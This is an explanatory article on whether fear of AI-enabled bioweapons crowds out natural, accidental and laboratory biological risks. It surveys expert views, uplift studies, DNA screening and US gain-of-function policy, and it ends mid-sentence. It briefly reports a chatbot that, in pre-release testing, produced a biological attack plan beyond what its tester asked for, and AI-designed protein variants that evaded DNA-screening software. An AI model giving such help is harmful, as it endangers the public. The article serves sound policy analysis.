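# Do pandemic-preparedness and biosafety experts think fear of AI-enabled bioweapons crowds out other biological risks?

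## The three claims behind the word "distraction"

An AI-enabled bioweapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately makes, alters or spreads with the help of artificial intelligence. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and many researchers have presented this danger as a leading reason to act on biological risk. Some professionals who manage outbreaks and laboratories respond that natural outbreaks, accidents and weak health systems need attention and money first, a complaint that can be summed up as "distraction".

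Some experts warn that fear of AI-enabled bioweapons could crowd out other biological risks by taking money, people or policy attention that those risks would otherwise have had. Much of the published criticism makes a narrower claim, either that the fear is greater than the evidence supports or that other dangers deserve more resources than they get. There is little evidence that resources have actually moved from one concern to the other. AI became a higher policy priority in the same years that the United States wound down parts of its biodefence system, but the timing is only weak evidence that one caused the other. In at least one case, the screening of mail-order DNA, worry about AI helped advance a safeguard that biosecurity experts had wanted for nearly two decades.

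### Three ways an outbreak can begin

A pathogen can pass from animals to people with no laboratory involved, which specialists call natural spillover. It can escape by accident, from a laboratory or from researchers collecting samples in the field. Or somebody can release it deliberately. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, lists all three for US policymakers and adds the slower problem of drug-resistant infections. (Steph Batalis is a biotechnology researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, at Georgetown University.)

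Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that the scenario he worries about most is an accidental release from a deliberate programme. People can also disagree about a pandemic's origin for years. Robert Kadlec, a former US preparedness official, argued in 2025 that COVID-19 began with a laboratory escape, a conclusion many virologists dispute. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) summarised the argument in its biosecurity reading list.

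An outbreak's origin matters most for prevention. Once people are falling ill, they need detection, vaccines, treatment and protective equipment whatever started it, so spending on these is origin-neutral preparedness. But the February 2026 War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* criticises the 2022 US biodefence strategy for bundling pandemics, weapons, farm diseases and laboratory safety and spreading them across fifteen agencies, when some of these threats call for fundamentally different responses.

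Much of the confusion in this field comes from two similar terms, biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety covers the practices and equipment that prevent accidental exposure to pathogens and accidental releases. Biosecurity covers protection against theft, diversion and misuse. A torn glove is a biosafety problem, and a vial missing from the freezer may be a biosecurity problem. A good inventory and a locked door help with both. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats the two as inseparable and counts most everyday measures, from staff training to waste management, as part of both.

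Gain-of-function research also falls in that overlap. The term literally means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but WHO's guidance uses it only for the disputed kind of work, which could make a pathogen more harmful. Scientists do this work to learn how a pathogen functions or to design vaccines. The resulting organism might leak, and the published findings might help someone with bad intentions, so the same experiment can alarm both people who worry about accidents and people who worry about weapons. Scientists also can't easily tell in advance which experiments count. For example, CSET researchers came across a mutation that strengthened a virus in cell culture but weakened it in living animals.

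### What the field wanted after COVID-19

The reforms that experts sought after the pandemic had little to do with AI. According to the online magazine Impakter, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), a watchdog convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, asked for independent monitoring, financing reform, fairer and more resilient research and supply chains, and wider cooperation between sectors. By 2025 it was urging governments to ratify, implement and fund the WHO Pandemic Agreement, according to its *Global health security hangs in the balance*. CSET researchers found that the United States relied on foreign vaccine producers and had too little spare manufacturing capacity at home. Batalis collected expert complaints about disease surveillance, chiefly that federal responsibility for it is fragmented.

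Laboratory specialists called for new oversight institutions. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, proposed a single body to handle both biosafety and biosecurity. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, wanted an independent authority over the life sciences. A gap that Batalis describes helps explain these proposals. Nearly all US oversight of risky experiments works through federal research grants, so privately funded work largely escapes it.

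Any of these people could have written the same requests if nobody had built a chatbot, which is why some of them saw AI's arrival in their field as an interruption.

### How AI entered the subject in 2023

*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on how AI might help someone misuse biology. That summer Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that within a few years AI could enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for regulating models that could help create new biological agents.

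Experts who discussed AI-enabled bioweapons were talking about more than one technology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then a researcher at Oxford, drew the distinction that most later writers use. He separated large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from what he named biological design tools, which are trained on biological data such as protein sequences and help to design proteins or other biological parts. A chatbot explains and advises in plain language, so its main effect would be on access, by making existing knowledge usable by more people. A design tool needs an expert user, and its main effect would be to raise the ceiling, the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Sandbrink worried most about the two in combination. He also called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that measure uplift, the extra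 ability a person gains from using an AI system rather than only the internet.

Both kinds of tool have advanced since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. It also covers two developments that don't fit neatly into just one of Sandbrink's categories: agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves, and AI-enabled autonomous laboratories.

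Governments responded quickly. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how far AI could worsen chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies. It also set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data than for general ones. Senators Markey and Budd proposed a bill on AI and biosecurity risk, which *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) cites as a sign of how fast the policy conversation was moving. New AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States later built biological tests for advanced models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces much of this activity to a burst of media coverage that often featured the heads of companies and think tanks.

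The Biden AI order's most concrete measure concerned screening by companies that make custom DNA, which means checking both the requested sequence and the customer. Most firms already did this voluntarily. The order made buying from a screening company a condition of federal research money, which CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes experts had recommended for nearly two decades. The White House text also directs that the annual results go to the director of the pandemic-preparedness office. The order is no longer in force, but the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the funding condition was renewed by Executive Order 14292, a May 2025 order whose stated purpose was to stop dangerous gain-of-function research. A rule introduced through AI policy is therefore now partly a matter of laboratory policy. This is an example of crowding in, where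 one concern brings attention to another, and the word "distraction" doesn't account for it.

### The CSET explainer

Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, published at the end of 2023, is the clearest early attempt to assess how much AI adds to biological risk. She begins with what people could do without AI, then asks what each kind of tool changes for a novice and for a trained scientist.

Her novice can already learn the basic concepts from school courses, online videos and published papers. A chatbot makes this information easier, and perhaps faster, to gather, but the novice still has to do the practical work, and much of the free material teaches only theory. Her expert doesn't need a chatbot for the basics but may use one for routine chores. Design tools could matter more to the expert because they narrow down which candidates are worth testing. Those candidates are still predictions, and they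 may behave quite differently when someone makes them in a laboratory.

Two of her points are often left out of the argument. The first is that the mere belief that chatbots make bioweapons easy may attract groups who had assumed such weapons were beyond them, so loud warnings carry their own risk. The second is that AI can contribute to accidents as well as attacks, for instance when a chatbot proposes an experiment and leaves out the safety precautions.

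Batalis concludes from this that governments should strengthen the ordinary rules for biological research, and that looking only at AI "may detract from existing, foundational biosecurity gaps". This is an early, explicit but cautious version of the distraction worry from inside the field. She writes "may", refers to attention rather than budgets, and names no programme that lost out. She also limited her analysis to the tools of autumn 2023, and her account of what a novice can do with AI is now more out of date than her case for laboratory oversight.

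### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

"AI is a distraction" can mean any of these:

1. The risk from AI-enabled bioweapons is overstated.
2. Other biological risks deserve more money and attention than they get.
3. Attention to AI takes money, people or policy time away from those other risks.

People move from the first or second claim to the third without noticing, but neither implies it. A virologist might think that a chatbot won't teach anyone to grow a virus, and also that the AI companies' testing budgets would never have gone to her lab. She thinks the risk is overstated but sees no crowding out. A county epidemiologist might be frightened of AI weapons and still want the next dollar spent on flu surveillance, without claiming that anyone has taken his money. The third claim can also be true when the first is false, because a real danger can still pull staff away from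 another.

Critics who want to show that the risk is overstated need the uplift studies that Sandbrink asked for, done on current models. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, declared the matter more or less settled in 2024. It relied on a RAND report which found that the language models of the day did not increase the risk of an attack, and on an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Axios reported in August 2026 that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and Anthropic has since published five case studies of users who sought its models' help with work it linked to biological weapons. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reported in September 2026, in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to bioweapons"),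 that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough. Their best argument is still that AI has not removed the need for manual laboratory work. Jha accepts that such barriers exist but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed within five years when so many people are now working on these things, a question that a study of average uplift can't answer.

Testing the claim about priorities means comparing how likely each kind of outbreak is, how bad it would be, and how much an extra dollar would do against it. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the GPMB finds that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging while investment lags. That is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show which risk should come first. The comparison is hard because there is a long record of natural outbreaks and almost none of AI-enabled ones. Sandbrink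 himself thought terrorism with a specially designed pathogen was improbable, but that such a pathogen could be far worse than anything in nature. How much weight to give a rare but possibly enormous harm is partly a question of values, so better data can't fully settle it.

Crowding out is the hardest of the three claims to establish because it is about cause. Budgets, job moves and meeting agendas can show that AI gained while something else lost, but the claim also requires evidence that the loser would otherwise have kept its share. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026) describes a gain and a loss that may not be causally linked. According to the summary, the meeting of AI and biology went from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. Over the same period, the United States shut down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House coordinating function. But the summary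 presents those closures as part of a wider change of policy, alongside withdrawal from the WHO and a collapse of political trust in public health. A government that had turned against public health might well have made the same cuts without any concern about AI.

### Who is speaking

Among public-health practitioners, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026, republished by Portside) that AI lowers barriers to knowledge, but she stresses that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* describes AI as useful for speeding up certain analyses and exposing old weaknesses in surveillance. Biosafety officers run safety programmes inside institutions, and David Gillum, who co-wrote the agency proposal, is one of the more prolific writers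 among them. Critics of risky research, including Kadlec, see the laboratory as the central problem. Specialists in AI and biology, such as Guerra in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), want layered defences in place before anyone demonstrates the danger.

Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University reviewed WHO's biosecurity guidance and, with Kadlec, helped to write the proposal for an independent authority. Another of WHO's reviewers, Tom Inglesby, directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a public-health centre that now publishes advice on which AI-enabled harms governments should tackle first. In August 2026 the Pandora Report's *Fauci Contempt Vote, AIxBio Threats, and One Health Fronts* advertised a workshop on AI-enabled biology whose hosts included CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Batalis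 is also hard to place, since in 2023 she co-wrote studies of vaccine factories and of gain-of-function research, and then wrote the explainer on AI.

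## The public-health argument: prepare for any outbreak, whatever its origin

The case for putting ordinary preparedness first rests on three claims. Nature already produces pathogens that can kill millions of people. AI gives a would-be attacker knowledge, but the attacker still has to do the laboratory work. Surveillance, vaccines and clean air help against an outbreak however it began. The conclusion is that governments should pay for these measures before defences aimed at AI in particular.

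Few experts accept all four steps, and one can accept the last while rejecting the first two. Arya Rao, Al Ozonoff and Pardis Sabeti, who study infectious disease at the Broad Institute, did roughly that in a 2024 opinion article in The Hill, *The next pandemic virus could be built using AI*. They argued that AI and genetic engineering "massively raise the risk" of an outbreak, and that a lone attacker probably has the necessary tools already. But they called for better public-health infrastructure, reasoning that the tactics that would stop an AI-made superbug are the same ones that stop flu. They therefore accept the claim about priorities but reject the claim that the risk is overstated. The distraction they complained of was the quarrel over COVID-19's origin, which they thought had drawn attention away from engineered pathogens.

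Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses himself, comes closest to holding the whole public-health argument. In an essay excerpted by Belshaw in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke accepts that somebody might kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent. But he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. He says surveillance, vaccination, antiviral research, cleaner indoor air and hand washing are what protect people. He complains that fear sells newsletter subscriptions and these measures don't, but his complaint is about readers' attention, not budgets.

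Other critics mean something different by distraction. Katelyn Jetelina, writing with the applied epidemiologist Claire Dillavou in the essay that Portside republished, wonders whether talk of doom distracts from the AI companies' power, wealth and use of natural resources. The virologist Angela Rasmussen goes further, accusing AI people of promoting "imaginary bioweapons" to keep their products from scrutiny, in a post quoted in Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026). Her criticism is that the risk is overstated for self-interested reasons, and it doesn't concern health budgets. Honigsbaum also quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who judged the net effect of chatbots on biosecurity risk "modest".

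Rasmussen and Endy were reacting to Anthropic's five case studies from September 2026. The physician Céline Gounder read the same cases differently. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) titles one section "I am very, very worried" and points to gaps in the rules on AI, DNA screening and risky research.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts anonymously for its *Anonymous answers*. One said AI had not significantly changed their priorities, and that the field should keep doing what it was doing, only more urgently. Another had heard for twenty years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist, and found the latest talk "a little too alarmist". A third considered ChatGPT no threat but had changed priorities because of protein-design tools, which will let people order dangerous DNA that existing screening doesn't recognise.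 Others said AI had changed their priorities. The interviews took place about a year before publication, when ChatGPT and AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's protein-structure tool) were the usual examples, so the remarks about chatbots describe models that are long out of date.

### Does nature set the limit?

Wilke argues that a virus usually can't be both very deadly and very contagious. The seasonal flu H3N2 attaches to a receptor in the upper airway and passes easily between people. The bird flu H5N1 attaches deep in the lungs, which makes the disease worse but limits its spread. Jetelina and Dillavou compare Ebola, which can kill up to 90% of patients but needs close contact to spread, with measles, which is far more contagious but far less deadly.

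Wilke adds that viruses with a fairly low death rate do the most damage overall. Many people with COVID-19 had such mild symptoms that they dismissed them and kept meeting others, and some spread the virus without symptoms. He considers it close to a perfect pandemic virus and doubts that a designed one could do more damage.

This trade-off generally holds, but it has exceptions. Smallpox spread from person to person and killed about 30% of the people who caught it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths from smallpox in 1519 and 1520. Much depends on timing, because early death or severe illness limits a patient's contacts, while someone who is infectious but feels well can pass the virus on even if they later become severely ill or die. Jetelina and Dillavou themselves call the trade-off very hard, but not impossible,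 to get around. It also doesn't rule out a pandemic worse than the last one. Experts told Fortune (2023) that a COVID variant might combine Omicron's spread with Delta's lethality, though they couldn't say how likely that was.

Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that engineered pathogens could be worse than any natural one. "We can do worse than nature," he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026, just as engineers make materials stronger than any found in nature. His main biological example is a set of AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers further trained a genome model on about 15,000 bacteria-infecting viruses and used it to design new ones. The most unusual differed by 7% from any known virus, and some outperformed their natural relatives.

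This is weaker support than it sounds. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* points out that the new viruses are still more than 90% similar to existing ones, and success against bacteria is little evidence of how a virus would spread between people. An older experiment that Rao, Ozonoff and Sabeti describe is arguably more worrying. In work published in 2001, scientists trying to sterilise mice added a single mouse immune gene to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed even vaccinated and genetically resistant mice. That shows engineering can make a virus deadlier and defeat a vaccine, but not that anyone can do so while also making the virus spread better. Wilke says the basic science for that combination has not been done.

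Even if a designed virus could be no worse than COVID-19, which is Wilke's upper limit, it could still kill millions of people. His reassurance therefore depends on how unlikely he thinks such a virus is.

### Knowledge and laboratory work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives the fullest defence of the second step. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that the main obstacle has always been tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, but still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff needed the designers to come and work beside them, and then three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. A protocol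 written by a chatbot would have left them with the same problem.

She also objects that most assessments stop at the design of an agent, even though a weapon still requires producing the agent at scale, stabilising it, testing it and finding a way to disperse it. In her view, exaggerating threats has already led to costly and ineffective programmes, including several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She doesn't say that these programmes left any health programme short of resources.

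The best-known evidence against her view is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Expert virologists wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong, often with a photograph of the dish. Each question might offer about ten explanations, of which perhaps one to five were right, and a candidate scored only by identifying all the right ones. Human experts who answered questions only in their own specialities got 22%. Moulange puts the best AI model, probably OpenAI's o3, at about 45% and teams of experts at about 40%. According to Transformer, o3 beat 94% of the individual virologists.

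On a written test, a model from early 2025 diagnosed failed experiments better than most specialists. That skill is a large part of what people had meant by tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in their head at once. Moulange concedes that the test can't measure how somebody holds a pipette.

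In a randomised trial published in February 2026, the non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a laboratory, with either a mid-2025 frontier chatbot or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbots made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but only about eight to eleven of the 153 participants (5–7%) finished, too few to reveal a modest advantage. The trial also left out the people who worry Moulange most, those with real training who can't yet do everything themselves. He expects AI to help this group, and he says the field has put too much effort into testing novices. Anthropic's studies of PhD-level biologists, as he summarises them, found little uplift from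 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a meaningful amount from Claude 4 Opus, and nearly enough from Claude 4.5 Opus to cross the company's preset threshold.

All of those models are now old. In a September 2026 post excerpted in *September 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), SecureBio says leading models beat experts at nearly every relevant capability it measures, and score three times as high as world-class experts on highly technical biology questions. SecureBio also says it can no longer infer a model's real-world risk from scores above the human level. Testing that risk directly would be unsafe, because it would mean asking the model to help build a weapon and checking whether the weapon works.

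SecureBio has since challenged the laboratory barrier. In a passage quoted in *October 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), its researchers estimate that a person can learn many of the skills for producing a virus in days and reach competence within a few weeks. They argue that nature already supplies plenty of dangerous pathogens that need only basic technique to grow, though they don't claim that such a person could then build a weapon. If they are right, Stepnogorsk is a less useful guide, since its staff were trying to manufacture a finished weapon on a large scale. But the same point strengthens the case for general preparedness, because an attacker who grows a natural pathogen will release something that health agencies already know.

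The line between knowledge and laboratory work is also less firm than the argument assumes, because AI can reduce the amount of lab work needed without doing any of it. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives the example of designing proteins that stick to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a team now has to make and test about two candidates for each success instead of a thousand. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, still thinks that AI can't invent a virus from nothing or free an attacker from the need for specialist supplies.

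Because the experiments are inconclusive, people rely on forecasts. Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1–2% for 2026, which Wiblin describes in his summary as consistent with an expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. If that annual chance held steady, the chance over ten years would be roughly 10–18%, and Moulange expects the annual chance to rise. Wilke would put the chance of such a pandemic close to zero. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what has held attackers back. A survey collects the judgement of people who face the same shortage of data, and it doesn't test any model.

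### Whether the same defences work

The third step has the widest support, including from the people who fear AI most. Moulange wants wastewater surveillance, vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, and buildings that keep indoor air nearly free of pathogens. Most of these measures would also fit on Wilke's list. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of things worth doing about biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Batalis, who had argued much the same in 2023, said that closing basic gaps would bring "the most bang for our buck".

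Junaid Nabi, a physician and a fellow at the Aspen Institute, thinks this consensus is a mistake. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, accepts that planning for all hazards together made sense while natural and weaponised pathogens faced similar evolutionary limits. He argues that an adversary with AI tools can design around defences built for natural disease. Surveillance that looks for variants of known pathogens may miss a sequence with no known relatives. Vaccines and drugs may fail against a virus altered to escape them. Pandemic planners also don't invest in tracing a culprit, because a natural outbreak has none, but a government can't deter or respond to an attack without knowing who did it.

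Nabi is right about attribution, since masks and vaccines don't identify an attacker. The detection problem is easier to solve. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that Britain's mSCAPE programme analyses all the genetic material in a sample, so its scientists don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. A vaccine's effectiveness, unlike an air filter's, may depend on the virus's genome. Sabeti's laboratory held an exercise on countering viruses designed to evade vaccines and found possible solutions, but each would take significant time and resources.

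General measures help least with prevention. Hospital surveillance, for example, can't close gaps in the software that DNA suppliers use for screening. Nabi describes a Microsoft-led test in which researchers used AI to produce 76,000 blueprints for variants of 72 harmful proteins. Several of the suppliers' screening programs failed to flag many of them, but updated software caught 97%.

Among these critics, only Nabi claims outright that one concern is taking money from another, and he reverses the usual complaint. He writes that pandemic programmes "crowd out" the monitoring of DNA orders and the forensic work needed to trace an attack. He contrasts about $20 billion of US pandemic-preparedness funding in 2024 with the small federal centre that tests AI models, which faced a proposed 35% cut. That contrast alone doesn't establish crowding out. He endorses a call for $8–10 million a year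 for federal AI testing, about 0.05% of that $20 billion, so the government could pay for it without noticeably weakening pandemic preparedness.

### A worked comparison

A formula makes the comparison of priorities concrete. For each way an outbreak might begin, multiply its probability by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm a measure would prevent. Add up the results and divide by the cost:

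value = Σ (probability × harm × share prevented) ÷ cost

Suppose two programmes each cost $1 billion a year (every number in this example is invented). The general programme pays for surveillance, masks and air filtration. The AI-specific programme pays for better DNA screening and safeguards on AI models.

| Origin | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Lives saved, general | Lives saved, AI-specific |
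|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 0 |
| Laboratory accident | 0.5% | 10 million | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 0 |
| AI-enabled attack | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | 1,500 (5%) | 12,000 (40%) |
| Total | | | 280,000 | 26,500 | 12,000 |

The general programme saves more than twice as many lives for the same money, even though it is much worse at stopping attacks. Nabi's objection hardly matters here, because even if the attacker evaded every general defence, the total would fall only from 26,500 to 25,000.

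If the chance of an attack is raised to 1% a year and nothing else changes, the general programme saves 40,000 lives and the AI-specific one saves 120,000. The AI-specific programme saves more lives whenever the chance is above about 0.24% a year. With these made-up inputs, someone who shares Moulange's forecast should fund the AI-specific programme first and someone who shares Wilke's should not, even if they agree on everything else in the table.

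Cost can also reverse the order. If the chance is again 0.1% but the AI-specific programme costs $200 million instead of $1 billion, it saves 60,000 lives per billion dollars, against 26,500 for the general one. A cheap enough programme can be worth funding even if the disaster it would stop is unlikely, which may be why DNA screening appeals even to people who think the fear of chatbots is overblown.

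A government can also fund both general preparedness and AI-specific measures, starting with the most useful parts of each. Kaelber thinks Wilke's dismissiveness breeds complacency, but still calls the ability to counter known pandemic viruses the "cornerstone" of defence against AI-enabled attack, and adds a few AI-specific measures. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a book-length work with Ashish Jha among its contributors, takes a similar approach. It covers AI models, biological data and DNA screening under prevention, then has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

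## The biosafety argument: accidents and risky experiments

General preparedness mostly helps after people have fallen ill, while biosafety specialists try to prevent outbreaks from starting in laboratories. They start with accidents because accidents keep happening, whereas AI-enabled attacks have no comparable history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, months after the epidemic had ended. The infection spread outside the laboratory and killed one researcher's mother.

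Most laboratory accidents are far smaller, and nobody has a good count of them. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, explain that reporting systems log incidents but often leave out near misses. If a technician notices a loose centrifuge lid before starting the machine, nobody falls ill and there may be nothing to report, so other laboratories never learn about the problem. Safety officers also can't point to the infections they prevented, though everyone can see the delays and paperwork.

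American reporting rules leave further gaps. The main biosafety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, according to an NIH comparison table (2026). An accident with an unmodified pathogen can therefore fall outside the guidelines, although a separate federal programme regulates the most dangerous agents.

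### Where biosafety officers put the blame

David Gillum wrote the white paper with Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats. They drew on a national survey of biosafety professionals, several workshops, and a two-day meeting in Arizona in March 2026. The participants thought the United States had enough expertise but often put authority in the wrong place.

A university's biosafety officer and its institutional biosafety committee, the local panel that reviews experiments, know the organism, the room and the people doing the work. But federal officials decide which experiments need oversight, and outside reviewers judge a project largely from documents. Several bodies may review the same project and impose conflicting requirements. Much of the risk arises between reviews, when checks are least likely, as new staff arrive or a team repeats an experiment on a larger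 scale.

Some officers told the project that they soften or withhold warnings because raising a concern can damage their standing or get them labelled as obstructive. The rules are often vague, so institutions choose whatever they could defend to an auditor, which may not be the safest option.

Gillum and Vogel don't blame AI for any of this. They say that biosafety loses out to research output, funding and reputation, which is a kind of crowding out by the university's own priorities. They come closest to the "distraction" complaint when they object that rare, extreme incidents shape rules for everyday work. A biosafety officer could easily extend that objection to AI-enabled bioweapons, but Gillum and Vogel's examples of rules written in response to crises are the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding and the changes that followed COVID-19.

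Much of this evidence is testimony from people who would gain authority and money if governments followed their advice. It shows what they think is wrong, but not how many accidents a better system would prevent, which would be hard to estimate because so few near misses are on record.

Other evidence suggests that the neglect predates chatbots. In *Building Resilience* (2025), Brookings' transcript of a 2025 event, Senator Gary Peters discussed a 2022 report he had helped lead, which made 17 recommendations on biosafety and preparedness. He thought the government had begun on six or seven of them and had fully carried out none. He said the biggest problem with the pandemic-preparedness law that took up some of them was funding.

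### AI as a cause of accidents

Some of the experts who worry most about laboratories see AI as one more reason to worry about them. Jha's greatest fear is an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme, which has a precedent in Sverdlovsk. In his scenario, the risk of an accident depends on someone starting such a programme. If AI tempts more groups to try, as Batalis feared in 2023, some of them could cause an outbreak through carelessness, even if they never finish a weapon. Jha has a commercial interest in the subject, as Axios notes that he has founded a company that aims to detect biological threats.

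A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that more laboratories are now doing risky research, and that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of success when they attempt experiments. Those experiments can succeed and still be unsafe, because a chatbot that helps an inexperienced team grow a virus doesn't improve the lab's ventilation or provide a colleague who notices bad habits.

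Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, described an "explosion" of high-risk research in *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been* (The Biologist, 2022), before ChatGPT existed. On her account, risky research was already growing, though AI may speed it up.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and another critic of risky research, is alarmed by AI because it could be misused, rather than because of accidents. An AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot produced a plan for an attack that went beyond anything he had thought to ask. He told The New York Times (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026) that the company then added safeguards, but he found them insufficient. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who took part in Gillum and Vogel's project, told the same newspaper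 that some of the chatbot conversations it had collected could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Neither man appears to see concern about AI as competing with concern about laboratories.

### American rules on risky experiments

The US government has rewritten its rules on dangerous experiments repeatedly since 2024. If fear of AI had displaced concern about laboratories, those revisions might show some sign of it.

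| Measure | What it covers | What it does about AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House policy, May 2024 | Federally funded research that others could misuse, or that could give a pathogen pandemic potential | Recommends oversight of models that could help design dangerous agents | Replaced in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research, including federally funded work abroad | Renews the DNA-screening condition from the 2023 AI order | In force; its pause on flagged research ends once agencies issue guidance and a review body exists |
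| Government-wide policy, July 2026 | Bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of borderline projects | Leaves most purely computational design alone; sets up a group to monitor AI and biology | Issued; agency guidance was due in mid-November |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy, August 2026 | Laboratory research with any biohazard at NIH-supported institutions | Reaches laboratory work, apparently not design on a computer | Draft; comments closed on 19 October |

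According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), COVID-19 and anger over US-funded virus research in Wuhan prompted the 2024 policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He took marks off because the public would learn too little about the experiments under review.

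The 2025 order went much further. Within two days NIH stopped considering new grants for research that the order defined as dangerous, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, called the order a "major step", according to Reason (2025). Lipsitch supported it more cautiously, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several other experts thought its wording was vague enough to cover fairly safe and useful studies.

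By September 2025 the administration had missed deadlines in the order. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came only in July 2026, fourteen months after the order. It binds every federal agency that funds life-science research, although news reports have called it an NIH policy. It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. A project that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, can't get federal money if the result could seriously harm society. If a project only might produce one, an independent body has to review it first. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

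The policy leaves open the gap in private research that Batalis described. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures and leaves the rest to a working group.

Reactions to the policy were mixed, even among people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch said the policy might be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", in remarks excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins who had largely welcomed the 2024 rules, thought the new ones were meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful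 work.

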